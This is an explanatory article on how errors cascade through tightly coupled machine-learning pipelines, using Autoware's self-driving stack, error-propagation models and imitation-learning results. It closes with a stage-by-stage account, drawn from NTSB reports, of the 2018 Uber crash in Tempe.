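# Cascading failure in tightly coupled machine-learning pipelines

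## What makes a machine-learning pipeline tightly coupled?

A machine-learning pipeline is a chain of processing stages in which each stage's output is the next stage's input, and at least one stage is a model that learned its task from examples. Self-driving car software is the standard example. Many alarm systems and groups of language-model agents that hand work to one another are also pipelines of this kind. A cascading failure occurs when an error in one stage causes errors in later stages and, through them, a failure of the whole system.

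An early error can cause a failure even when the later stages work as designed. If a car's software mistakes a pedestrian for a plastic bag, a planner designed to drive over plastic bags may hit the pedestrian. An Uber test vehicle also misclassified a pedestrian before its fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. How far such an error spreads, and how much time remains to correct it, depends on how tightly the stages are coupled. The coupling depends a good deal on the interfaces, meaning what each stage passes to the next.

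### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a person is crossing the road ahead of a self-driving car and a camera takes one picture. Autoware, an open-source driving system with detailed published interfaces, gives a concrete example of what happens next. The values in the right-hand column are invented for illustration.

| Stage | What it passes on | The person in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Camera images and lidar points (distances measured by laser) | A patch of pixels, a few dozen points |
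| Detection | A position and shape for each object | Something upright, 25 m ahead |
| Classification | A class and a probability | Pedestrian, 0.8 |
| Tracking | An identity number and a velocity | Object 41, moving left at 1.4 m/s |
| Prediction | Likely future paths | A path across the car's lane |
| Planning | A trajectory: positions, speeds, accelerations | A stop short of the crossing |
| Control | Steering angle, target speed and acceleration | Firm braking |

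One model often does both detection and classification. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes one set-up in which an image detector draws a box around a person and attaches a class to it. A separate step groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and gives each cluster the class of the box it falls into. From then on, the pipeline treats a class inferred from the image as a property of a solid object at a known distance.

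The class has to come from a fixed list. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists twelve classes, including car, truck, bicycle, pedestrian, animal and unknown. Autoware runs on a messaging framework called ROS, the Robot Operating System. The ROS message *ObjectClassification* carries the class as a code number, such as 1 for a car or 7 for a pedestrian, along with a probability between 0 and 1.

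The tracker then links detections over time to estimate velocity, and publishes its list of objects ten times a second. It accepts results from up to twelve detectors. A configuration file fixes in advance whether the tracker relies on each detector's classes, sizes and orientations, so the tracker keeps relying on a usually good detector even when its results are temporarily bad.

The next stage predicts how objects will move, by default from the lanes on a map. Autoware also offers a learned predictor, which publishes only objects whose classes are on a chosen list. In Autoware's example, the list holds cars and pedestrians, so an object classed as "bicycle" would not appear in the output. The planner turns what it receives into a trajectory. According to Autoware's *Control component design*, the last stage converts that trajectory into a steering angle, a speed and an acceleration, and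 a gate limits abrupt values before they reach the vehicle.

### Two things called a label

The field that holds the code number in the ROS message is named "label", which can be confused with a training label. People assign training labels months earlier, before deployment, when they prepare the examples from which the model will learn. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes how this is done for object recognition. A person draws a box around every object in every training image and assigns a class to the contents. The class that the running system assigns to the person on the crossing is called a classification.

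A wrong classification affects one object at one moment and may be corrected in the next frame, but a wrong training label becomes part of what the model learns from. A learned component's training examples take the place of a written specification, as the National Academies point out, so mislabelled examples amount to mistakes in the specification. They may do no visible harm, or they may make the model worse at recognising a whole kind of object in every vehicle that runs it.

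Correct labels do not guarantee correct classifications, either. The training images may leave out some conditions, and learning methods tend to give up accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones. A model can also learn an accidental pattern. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

### Coupling and complexity

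The sociologist Charles Perrow made coupling a central term in accident research with *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He sorted systems along two dimensions, and his 2001 encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, lists the characteristics of each.

In a tightly coupled system, processing cannot wait, the steps must follow a fixed order, only one method achieves the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. The only buffers and substitutes are those the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, change the order or find a replacement on the spot.

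The other dimension runs from linear to complex interactions. In a linear system, the parts affect one another in ways that operators expect and can follow. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. The signs of it that Perrow lists include feedback loops, indirect information about the state of the system, and common-mode connections, where several parts depend on the same component.

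Perrow's examples show that complexity and coupling can vary independently. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, because the failure of one part is easy to understand but impossible to isolate. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a substitute can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in such systems, a view that Dulac and colleagues consider too pessimistic.

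A driving pipeline has most of the features of tight coupling, the most obvious being time pressure. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book on a patient-safety site, defines a process as tightly coupled if it must finish within a certain period once it is in motion. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres between two outputs of a tracker that publishes ten times a second, and it reaches a person 25 metres ahead in under two seconds.

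Some of this pressure is a matter of choice, though. When a vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres away, the National Academies recommend that the vehicle slow down and move closer, which may allow recognition. Slowing down creates slack. The distance that air traffic control keeps between aircraft also provides slack, and Dulac and colleagues note that it leaves room to correct a controller's mistake before it endangers anyone.

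The order of the stages is fixed as well. Tracking needs detections and prediction needs tracks, so a planner cannot start from the image and get the object's class later. The usual interface also does not give later stages the raw data to re-examine. ROS's *Classification*, a general message format for classifier results, omits the source image or point cloud, so a stage that needs it must retrieve it separately by matching time stamps.

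Autoware is less tightly coupled here than a simple chain would be. According to Autoware's *Planning*, the planner also receives the lidar points of obstacles directly, without any object class, shape or velocity. If the detector misses the person, the planner may still use those points to stop the car, but it cannot tell from them that the obstacle is a pedestrian about to take another step.

Autoware's developers have also made the pipeline's timing less tightly coupled. In an earlier design, a merging step waited for the slower of two detectors and produced nothing for a frame if either result was missing. The current tracker queues results as they arrive and publishes on a timer, so a late detector no longer holds up the others. This change does much less to contain wrong results, because a misclassification that arrives on time passes through the queue like any other message.

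It is harder to say whether the interactions are linear or complex. The pipeline looks like an assembly line on a diagram, which Perrow counts as linear, but one output feeds several modules. For example, an object's class determines whether the learned predictor publishes the object. Autoware's *Crosswalk* module uses the class to select the objects for which the car may have to stop. By default, the *Road User Stop* module reacts to pedestrians and bicycles and ignores motorcycles and objects of unknown class. The *Avoidance module for static objects* does not steer around pedestrians or bicycles near a crosswalk, because the car ought to stop for them if they are crossing.

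When several modules read an object's class from the same place, one wrong class can change several decisions at once, and agreement among the modules is weak evidence that the class is right. Some pipelines also feed tracked objects back to the detection stage, to fill in when the detector briefly loses something. Shared inputs and feedback are both marks of complexity in Perrow's sense.

The simplest cascade does not require complexity. Perrow reserves the term "system accident" for two or more failures that interact in a way nobody anticipated. A single misclassification that passes straight through to the brakes is closer to his example of a dam, where one component fails and nothing isolates the failure. Dulac and colleagues add that components can interact unsafely even when they all operate as specified. This possibility fits pipelines well, though Perrow's emphasis on failures tends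 to hide it.

### Primary, propagated and silent errors

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, distinguish primary errors from propagated errors. A stage makes a primary error by itself, even on correct input, as when a detector misses a person in a sharp image. A propagated error occurs because the stage's input was already wrong. In their example, a noisy image leads to a missed detection, which leads to an error in locating the object.

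The distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply to a log file because, as Pan and colleagues observe, nothing in a late-stage error indicates which kind it is. An upstream error makes a downstream error more likely but not certain. A tracker, for example, may well carry an object across a single missed frame.

A silent error is a wrong output that looks valid, so no downstream component flags it. Both primary and propagated errors can be silent. For example, suppose a classifier should return 7, the class code for a pedestrian. If a fault changed the 7 to 200, a one-line check could reject the message, because the highest code is 11. If the classifier returned 10, the code for things a car can safely drive over, the check would accept it.

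Checks further down the pipeline have the same limitation when they test only form. Autoware requires the vehicle interface to report an error if commands arrive too often or too rarely, if a target value is unacceptable, or if the vehicle fails to achieve the target. A smooth command that arrives on time but tells the vehicle to drive through an occupied crossing triggers none of these errors. Detecting it requires a check that senses the road independently, such as automatic emergency braking.

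Learned models are prone to silent errors because of how they compute answers. A typical classifier calculates a score z for every class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The probabilities are always positive and add up to 1. With scores of 2 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for bicycle, they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the answer is "car". Given a picture of fog, or of an object that no training image contained, the classifier does the same calculation and returns an answer without crashing or producing an error message.

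Detectors can also be silently wrong by leaving something out. They discard candidates that score below a threshold, which is 0.35 in Autoware's basic lidar detector. If a person scores 0.3, the detector drops them from its output list, which remains valid even if it is now empty.

Designers can add safeguards such as an "unknown" class or a separate detector for novel inputs. According to the National Academies, neither is dependable, because a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its known classes apart and may represent a new kind of object just as it represents a familiar one. Even a correct "unknown" label helps only if later stages treat it with caution. By default, the Road User Stop module does not stop for an object with that label, although other parts of the planner may.

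The probability in the message could also serve as a warning, provided it is calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated probability of 0.8 are right about 80 per cent of the time. Calibration depends on test data that resemble conditions on the road. Even a calibrated probability gives no warning if the later stage reads only the class.

Much ordinary software fails visibly. A program that tries to open a missing file, for example, usually stops at that line. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* contrasts a server that crashes or an application that throws an error with a perception system that keeps running while mistaking a truck for sky.

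Conventional code can also pass on plausible but wrong output, although this is how learned models ordinarily fail. *Robust AI* describes a case at Facebook in which a hardware or software fault occasionally returned a file size of zero for intact files. Decompression then failed, and entries went missing from the output database. Zero is a valid file size, and the fault was hard to diagnose because the same kind of computation often gave the right answer.

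### Wrong information and overload

Cascading failure in power grids and server farms usually has a different mechanism, the load cascade, in which work that exceeds capacity spreads from one component to others. When a transmission line drops out, its current shifts to other lines. If this overloads another line, that line drops out too, and the rest must carry even more. The same happens with servers when one fails and the others take over its requests.

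In the pipeline on the crossing, false information about the world spreads along the flow of data, even if every stage has capacity to spare. Remedies for overload, such as adding capacity or shedding some of the demand, do not stop an information cascade, and extra computers would only process the false information sooner. Stopping the cascade requires another source of evidence about what is on the road. Overload is also easier to notice, since lights go out and requests time out, while a pipeline with a wrong class in it can report normal operation until the collision.

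The two mechanisms can reinforce each other inside a single vehicle. Autoware takes longer to cluster lidar points as the number of points and images grows, so a busy scene can slow that stage down. Lost data can also turn into wrong data, because one of Autoware's detectors, which combines cameras and lidar, keeps using the last image from each camera even when that image is old. If a camera feed drops out under load, the detector could be working from an image taken before the person stepped off the kerb.

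Some real failures have combined both on a much larger scale. On 14 August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio electricity company stopped working without alerting the control room. The operators saw no new alarms and did not realise that their lines were failing one after another. The overload then spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario and cut off power to about 50 million people.

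## How does one small error grow as it passes down the chain?

A common way to estimate the reliability of a chain is to multiply the reliabilities of its parts. If each of five stages is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all five are right is 0.99 to the fifth power, or 95.1 per cent. This assumes that the stages err independently, meaning that a tracker, for example, is right 99 per cent of the time whatever the detector sends it.

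Stages in a pipeline rarely err independently. Developers usually measure a stage's accuracy on good input, and that accuracy drops when an earlier stage passes on an error. Stages can also fail together because of an outside cause. If fog makes all five stages fail in the same 1 per cent of frames, and they are right in every other frame, the whole chain is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95.1 per cent if their errors were independent. The 95.1 per cent figure is also the chance that no stage errs, and a pipeline can still act correctly when one does. A car may brake in time even though its detector missed the pedestrian in one frame.

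### Two error rates for each stage

A better estimate gives each stage two error rates, q on good input and p on bad input. If e(k) is the probability that stage k's output is wrong, the next stage receives good input with probability 1 − e(k) and bad input with probability e(k). Its own error rate is then

e(k+1) = q·(1 − e(k)) + p·e(k) = q + (p − q)·e(k)

The table shows the error rate at each stage when q is 0.01 and the first stage errs 1 per cent of the time.

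| Stage | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 4.9% |

Tight coupling means that p is near 1. When p is exactly 1, no stage ever repairs an error, and the last stage is wrong 4.9 per cent of the time, which matches the 95.1 per cent accuracy given by the product rule. The product rule is correct for the final output only in this case. When p is 0.1, a chain of any length is only slightly less accurate than a single stage.

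The difference is much larger when the first stage is known to be wrong about an object. The fifth stage is then wrong 66 per cent of the time if p is 0.9, but only 1.1 per cent if p is 0.1, so the early error has almost no effect by the end of the loosely coupled chain.

p is lower when a later stage can use other evidence, such as earlier frames that let a tracker keep following an object when the detector misses it. The formula is crude because it uses one p for all stages and all kinds of bad input, and because it treats every output as either right or wrong. A position that is 5 centimetres off counts the same as a missing pedestrian, and the formula ignores changes in the size of an error, which can be large as it passes down the chain.

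### Amplification

Some stages turn a small error into a large one by arithmetic alone. The simplest way to estimate an object's speed is to subtract its position in one frame from its position in the next and divide by the time between them. Suppose the random error in each position has a standard deviation of about 0.2 metres and is independent from frame to frame. The difference between two positions then has an error of √2 × 0.2, or about 0.28 metres. If the frames are 0.1 seconds apart, the speed error is about 2.8 metres per second, twice the walking speed of the person on the crossing. A predictor that assumes this speed for the next three seconds misplaces the person by about 8.5 metres.

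No stage has malfunctioned here. The detector's 0.2-metre error might be well within its specification, and the tracker's and predictor's calculations are correct. An engineer who tested only the detector would have little reason to worry.

The kind of error matters as well as its size, because only errors that vary from frame to frame grow. If a misaligned sensor puts everything 0.2 metres too far to the left, the offset is the same in both frames and cancels out in the subtraction, so the speed is right even though the position is wrong.

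Real trackers reduce the problem by using more frames. Fitting a straight line through eleven positions, which span one second, cuts the speed error in this example to about 0.19 metres per second, and the resulting position error after three seconds to about 0.6 metres. The fit needs a second of history, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres, and it assumes that the person kept a steady pace. A tracker that loses an object's history, as the Uber vehicle's did before the Tempe crash, has to restart from a poor estimate.

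### Thresholds

Amplification is roughly proportional, so half the noise gives half the speed error. At a threshold, the effect is not proportional to the error. Suppose a classifier gives a cyclist a probability of 0.46 for "bicycle" and 0.44 for "motorcycle", and a little noise swaps the two numbers. The cyclist's class changes, and so do the rules applied downstream. Autoware's Road User Stop module ignores motorcycles by default, so a change of 0.02 in a score could remove a reason to stop. A larger drop in the probability of "bicycle", from 0.95 to 0.75, would have changed nothing downstream.

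A threshold therefore removes most small errors and turns a few into complete ones. This makes an average p misleading, because objects near the boundary between two classes are at far greater risk than average.

Thresholds can apply to time too. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) ran Autoware in a simulator on a 60-metre drive with a lane change, which the car normally finished in 30 seconds. When they added four vehicles in the next lane, the share of frames that took more than 100 milliseconds to process rose from 13.8 to 23 per cent. The detector was as accurate as before, but the system dropped the late frames, and the tracker deletes any object that goes undetected for more than a second. When a deleted object was detected again, it had no history, so its predicted path was poor, and the car replanned so often that it stopped indefinitely.

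Shorter gaps did much less harm in a separate test by Pham and colleagues on recorded data. At most two frames in a row went missing, and the predicted end points moved by no more than 0.34 metres on average. That test used a different predictor, so the comparison is loose, but the result fits the idea that the one-second limit explains the difference.

### Lost information

Each interface also discards information. A camera image may show which way a pedestrian is facing, but the message to the next stage may contain only a class, a position and a size. Information theory limits how much of the lost information later stages can recover.

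The limit is called the data processing inequality. Let y be the fact of interest, x the image, and z the label that a classifier computes from the image. If z depends on y only through x, then

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose pedestrians at a kerb are equally likely to cross or to wait, and the image always reveals which. The image then carries one bit of information about the choice. The label "pedestrian" is the same in both cases and carries none, and no amount of later computation on the label alone can bring the missing bit back.

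Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result for classification errors. An ideal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities, never does better with processed input than with the original. The processed input can be computed from the original, so a decision rule that starts from the original can always match one that starts from the processed version.

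Simplifying data can still help a pipeline. Turgeman and Tirer also prove that some processing helps when a classifier learns from a limited number of examples, as real classifiers do. Their setting has two classes, each a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier that assigns a new point to the nearer of two estimated centres. The helpful processing removes dimensions while keeping the centres the same distance apart.

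With 1,000 dimensions, ten training examples per class, and centres four standard deviations apart, their formula gives the classifier an error rate of about 30 per cent. Reducing the data to 100 dimensions lowers that rate to about 10 per cent, while an ideal classifier would err 2.3 per cent of the time with or without the reduction. A detector that turns millions of pixels into a short list of objects may similarly make the later stages' task easier to learn. The inequality concerns what can be known from the list, not what a trained model manages to learn.

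The limit also applies only to a stage whose sole input is a single label. A tracker that combines labels for the same object from twenty frames may well correct for one wrong label. Autoware's planner receives lidar points as well as the object list, so it has information that does not come through the detector. Without such additional information, a later stage cannot distinguish a wrong label from a right one, and p is close to 1.

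### Feedback

Errors can pass from a car's sensors to its brakes, but the car's actions also change what its sensors record next. If an error leaves the car a little too far to one side, the next images differ slightly from those of normal driving, and a model trained on normal driving may be less accurate on them. Its next error can then take the car further off course.

The best-known analysis of this loop comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Suppose the model disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, and the task lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the model's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, a bound that grows with the square of the task's length.

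*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short intuitive argument for why the total error grows with the square of the number of steps, T. The model makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it fails at all T − t + 1 steps from t onward. Multiplying the two and summing over t gives roughly εT²/2 expected failures when errors are rare.

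A model makes five decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong. Over 20 seconds, or 100 steps, it would lose 0.1 steps on average if each error affected only the step on which it happened. If the first error ruins the rest of the run, the average loss is about 4.9 steps, and the upper bound is 10. Over 40 seconds, these figures become 0.2, 19 and 40.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes little. The error rate ε is an average over the situations the expert encounters, so it gives no information about any others. The argument assumes a deterministic expert, one that always acts the same way in the same situation, and makes no allowance for recovery. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the cost does grow this fast in some tasks. In many others, a small deviation corrects itself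 within a few steps.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which trains the model on the situations that its own errors create. The expert first demonstrates the task, and a model learns from the recordings. The model then does the task, sometimes with the expert taking over part of the time. The expert gives the correct action for every situation that arose, the developers add these answers to the training data, and a new model learns from all the data. After many rounds, the developers keep the model that performs best on validation data.

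With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate over the situations that the models themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If a mistake cannot be undone, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* also concludes that querying an expert brings no improvement in the worst case.

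Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, so a steering error can send the kart over the edge. A model that learned only from the expert's laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, a model trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them.

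In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that the choice of training loss accounts for part of the quadratic growth. They trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability. With a deterministic expert and a given number of demonstrations, the bound on how much worse the model performs than the expert then grows only linearly with the length of the task. The result assumes that the model uses the same policy at every step and can represent the expert's behaviour. Under these conditions, querying the expert again offers no general advantage.

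The error can grow faster, however, when actions are continuous, as steering and braking are. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that it can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances fade quickly, if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. Their proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations, and any policy that copies the expert well will destabilise one of them. The result describes the worst case and does not apply if the demonstrations are varied enough.

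*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to avoid exponential growth in error without calling the expert back. If the system is stable without any control, the policy can commit to several actions before it takes new input. If the system is not stable without control, adding random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations helps, because the recordings then include recoveries. Committing to several actions loosens the coupling between one input and the next action, but on a road it would also delay the response to someone who steps off the kerb.

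Feedback can also shrink errors. When a self-driving car drifts left, its perception system detects the shift in the lane marking and the controller steers back. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model perception that switches at random between modes, such as detecting the car ahead and missing it, with noise in every measurement. They derive a condition on the controller and the switching rates under which the mean squared driving error stays bounded.

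Suppose, in a one-dimensional example with invented numbers, that the error shrinks at a rate of 1 per second while detection works and grows at a rate of 0.5 per second during a gap. If gaps last half a second on average, the condition holds as long as fewer than two gaps begin per second of working detection. If they average a full second, the condition fails no matter how rare gaps are, because the occasional very long gap dominates the mean squared error. Yan and colleagues applied their method to simulated adaptive cruise control. The method covers missed detections and noise, but misclassified objects would need a different model.

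### Counting propagated errors over time

The formula with p and q follows one input down the chain, but an operating vehicle produces a stream of errors at every stage. An engineer may want to know how many of the later errors came from upstream. Pan and colleagues, who made the distinction between primary and propagated errors described earlier, built a statistical model for this purpose.

In their model, a stage's error rate at any moment has a constant part, for primary errors, and an extra part that jumps after each upstream error and then fades. In the version they use for their numerical example, the rate is

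λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α·β·exp(−β·(t − t_j))

where the sum runs over all earlier upstream errors and t_j is the time of each. The weight α is the average number of downstream errors that one upstream error eventually causes, and β sets how quickly the effect fades. The fading reflects the steady arrival of new sensor data, which corrects or replaces the old. Unlike p, the weight α can be greater than 1, since one missed detection may spoil several later estimates.

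Their example has two upstream modules that each err 0.2 times per unit of time, and one downstream module with a base error rate of 0.5. Both weights and both fading rates are 0.3. In the long run, the downstream module errs at a rate of 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, of which 0.12, or about 19 per cent, is propagated from upstream. Perfect upstream modules would therefore remove about a fifth of the downstream errors.

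The log does not show which errors were propagated, but the model can estimate the probability that a given error was. Just after one isolated upstream error, the downstream error rate rises from 0.5 to 0.59, so a downstream error at that moment has about a 15 per cent chance of having been propagated.

Pan and colleagues estimate the weights by comparing the times of downstream errors with those of earlier upstream errors. They speed this up by cutting the record into shorter windows, but windows that are too short distort the estimates. In simulated records 5,000 time units long, where the true weights were 0.3, windows of 50 units gave estimates of about 0.28. With windows of 10 units, the estimates fell to 0.25 and the base rate came out too high, because cutting the record separated some errors from their causes, so those errors looked primary.

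They then tried the model in a driving simulator, injecting errors into camera-based and lidar-based detection and recording the resulting errors in locating objects. They ran each of seven weather settings 30 times, for 200 seconds a run. Four settings kept the weather constant (clear, snow, rain or fog), and in the other three, snow, rain or fog came and went. The chance of an injected error ranged from zero in clear weather to 60 per cent in fog. They fitted the model to the first 180 seconds of each run and used it to predict the number of errors in the last 20.

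The propagation model was compared with three standard reliability models that ignore propagation, including one with a constant error rate. When the bad weather persisted, all the models predicted about equally well, since a steady stream of errors is easy to extrapolate. When it was intermittent, the propagation model was clearly more accurate. The test design probably helped, because the last 20 seconds fell inside a spell of bad weather, which favours a model that responds to recent upstream errors over one that follows a smooth long-term trend.

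Some of the assumptions are also generous. Errors can come only from the stage immediately before, the base rate never changes, and modules working side by side err independently after accounting for the weather. A fault shared by the two detectors, such as a power problem, would violate the last assumption. Pan and colleagues have not yet tested the model on data from real roads, where nobody controls when errors begin.

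## What went wrong, stage by stage, in the investigated robotaxi crashes?

Public accounts of two self-driving car crashes are detailed enough to trace an error from the sensors to the brakes. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman more than five seconds after its software detected her. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a woman after another car threw her into its path, and then dragged her along the road. Investigators found no failed sensor or computer in either case.

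### Tempe: a person with a changing class

The main source for the Tempe crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental driving system was driving at about 72 km/h (45 mph) on a street-lit road. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, away from any crosswalk.

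Radar first picked her up when she was about 107 metres ahead. The table follows the software's record from then on.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
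| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Registers an emergency, suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The car slowed slightly in the last few seconds, but only because its route turned right at the next junction, and it hit her at 63 km/h.

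NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes how the software used an object's class to predict its path. The software first gave the object a goal typical of its class, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was usually to follow that lane. It then combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to generate several possible paths.

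When the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's history. It then had only one position for the woman and could not measure her speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the class lasted a little longer, the software applied the lane-following goal and predicted that she would move along the left lane. Until the last second and a half, both predictions placed her outside the car's path, although she was walking towards its lane.

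The software may have been designed to discard an object's history because a new class could mean that the tracker had picked up a different object, whose earlier positions would be misleading. In Tempe, the object was the same pedestrian throughout, and her past positions would have shown her moving sideways across the road whether the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object.

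The software also treated any object classed as "other" as stationary. It gave the object no goal, because it had no basis for guessing where an unknown thing was heading, and regarded it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. This is sensible for a bin at the roadside, but it makes an unidentified moving object look safer than an identified one.

Correct classification might not have been enough either. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because its design did not account for jaywalking. It could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training covered jaywalking.

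It is less clear why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the missing crosswalk, but also says the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and only failed to expect them to cross there. The missing crosswalk therefore better explains why the software mispredicted her path than why it misclassified her. The bicycle may have made her harder to classify, though that is a guess.

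The plan made 1.5 seconds before impact was a reasonable response to a wrong input. The software had again classified her as "other", placed her partly in the car's lane and assumed that she was standing still. It planned to pass on her right, which would have worked well for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right. The plan lasted 0.3 seconds, until the software placed her fully in the car's path and could no longer steer around her.

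### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car had to brake harder than 7 m/s², or change its braking faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. When the software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The developers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for hazards that did not exist. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

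If the hazard was still there after a one-second pause, the software checked whether braking within its limits could prevent the collision, and braked if it could. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the severity of the impact. In Tempe, braking within those limits could not have prevented the collision, either before or after the pause.

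The pause accounts for only part of the speed at impact. Under the limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach their limit of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within those limits from the start of the emergency would have lowered the impact speed from 63 km/h to between 50 and 56 km/h.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it took control. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between competing commands.

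After the crash, Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software registered an emergency. The car avoided her in 17 of the variations, because braking delayed it enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Any rule that reserves hard braking for cases where it will certainly prevent a collision has a weakness, because a pedestrian keeps moving and a delay of a few tenths of a second can be enough for them to get clear.

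Volvo's figures are probably somewhat too favourable, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked at a constant speed in a straight line. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also ran a physical test of the scenario on a closed course, using a standard car of the same model and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

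Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its errors set off no alarm because "bicycle" was an allowed class and "stationary" an allowed prediction. The system could alert the operator, and had done so about 19 minutes before the crash, when it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later. But it gave no alert when its classification of the object ahead changed repeatedly within three seconds, although the changes were evidence that the software could not identify the object.

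### The operator and the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and while the car was moving, she looked down towards where she had put it 34 per cent of the time. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds after.

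An attentive operator could probably have prevented the collision. The car came out of a long bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the woman was then in plain view about 74 metres ahead. Full braking begun within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond.

Uber accepted weak emergency braking in its software because it relied on this operator to brake instead, but it had also made the operator's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person with a tablet, which let the company run more cars. A second person might have seen the hazard, and might also have discouraged the operator from watching television at the wheel.

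Supervisors could review video from a camera facing the operator, but they rarely did. The investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine of them. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also did the work of a safety manager.

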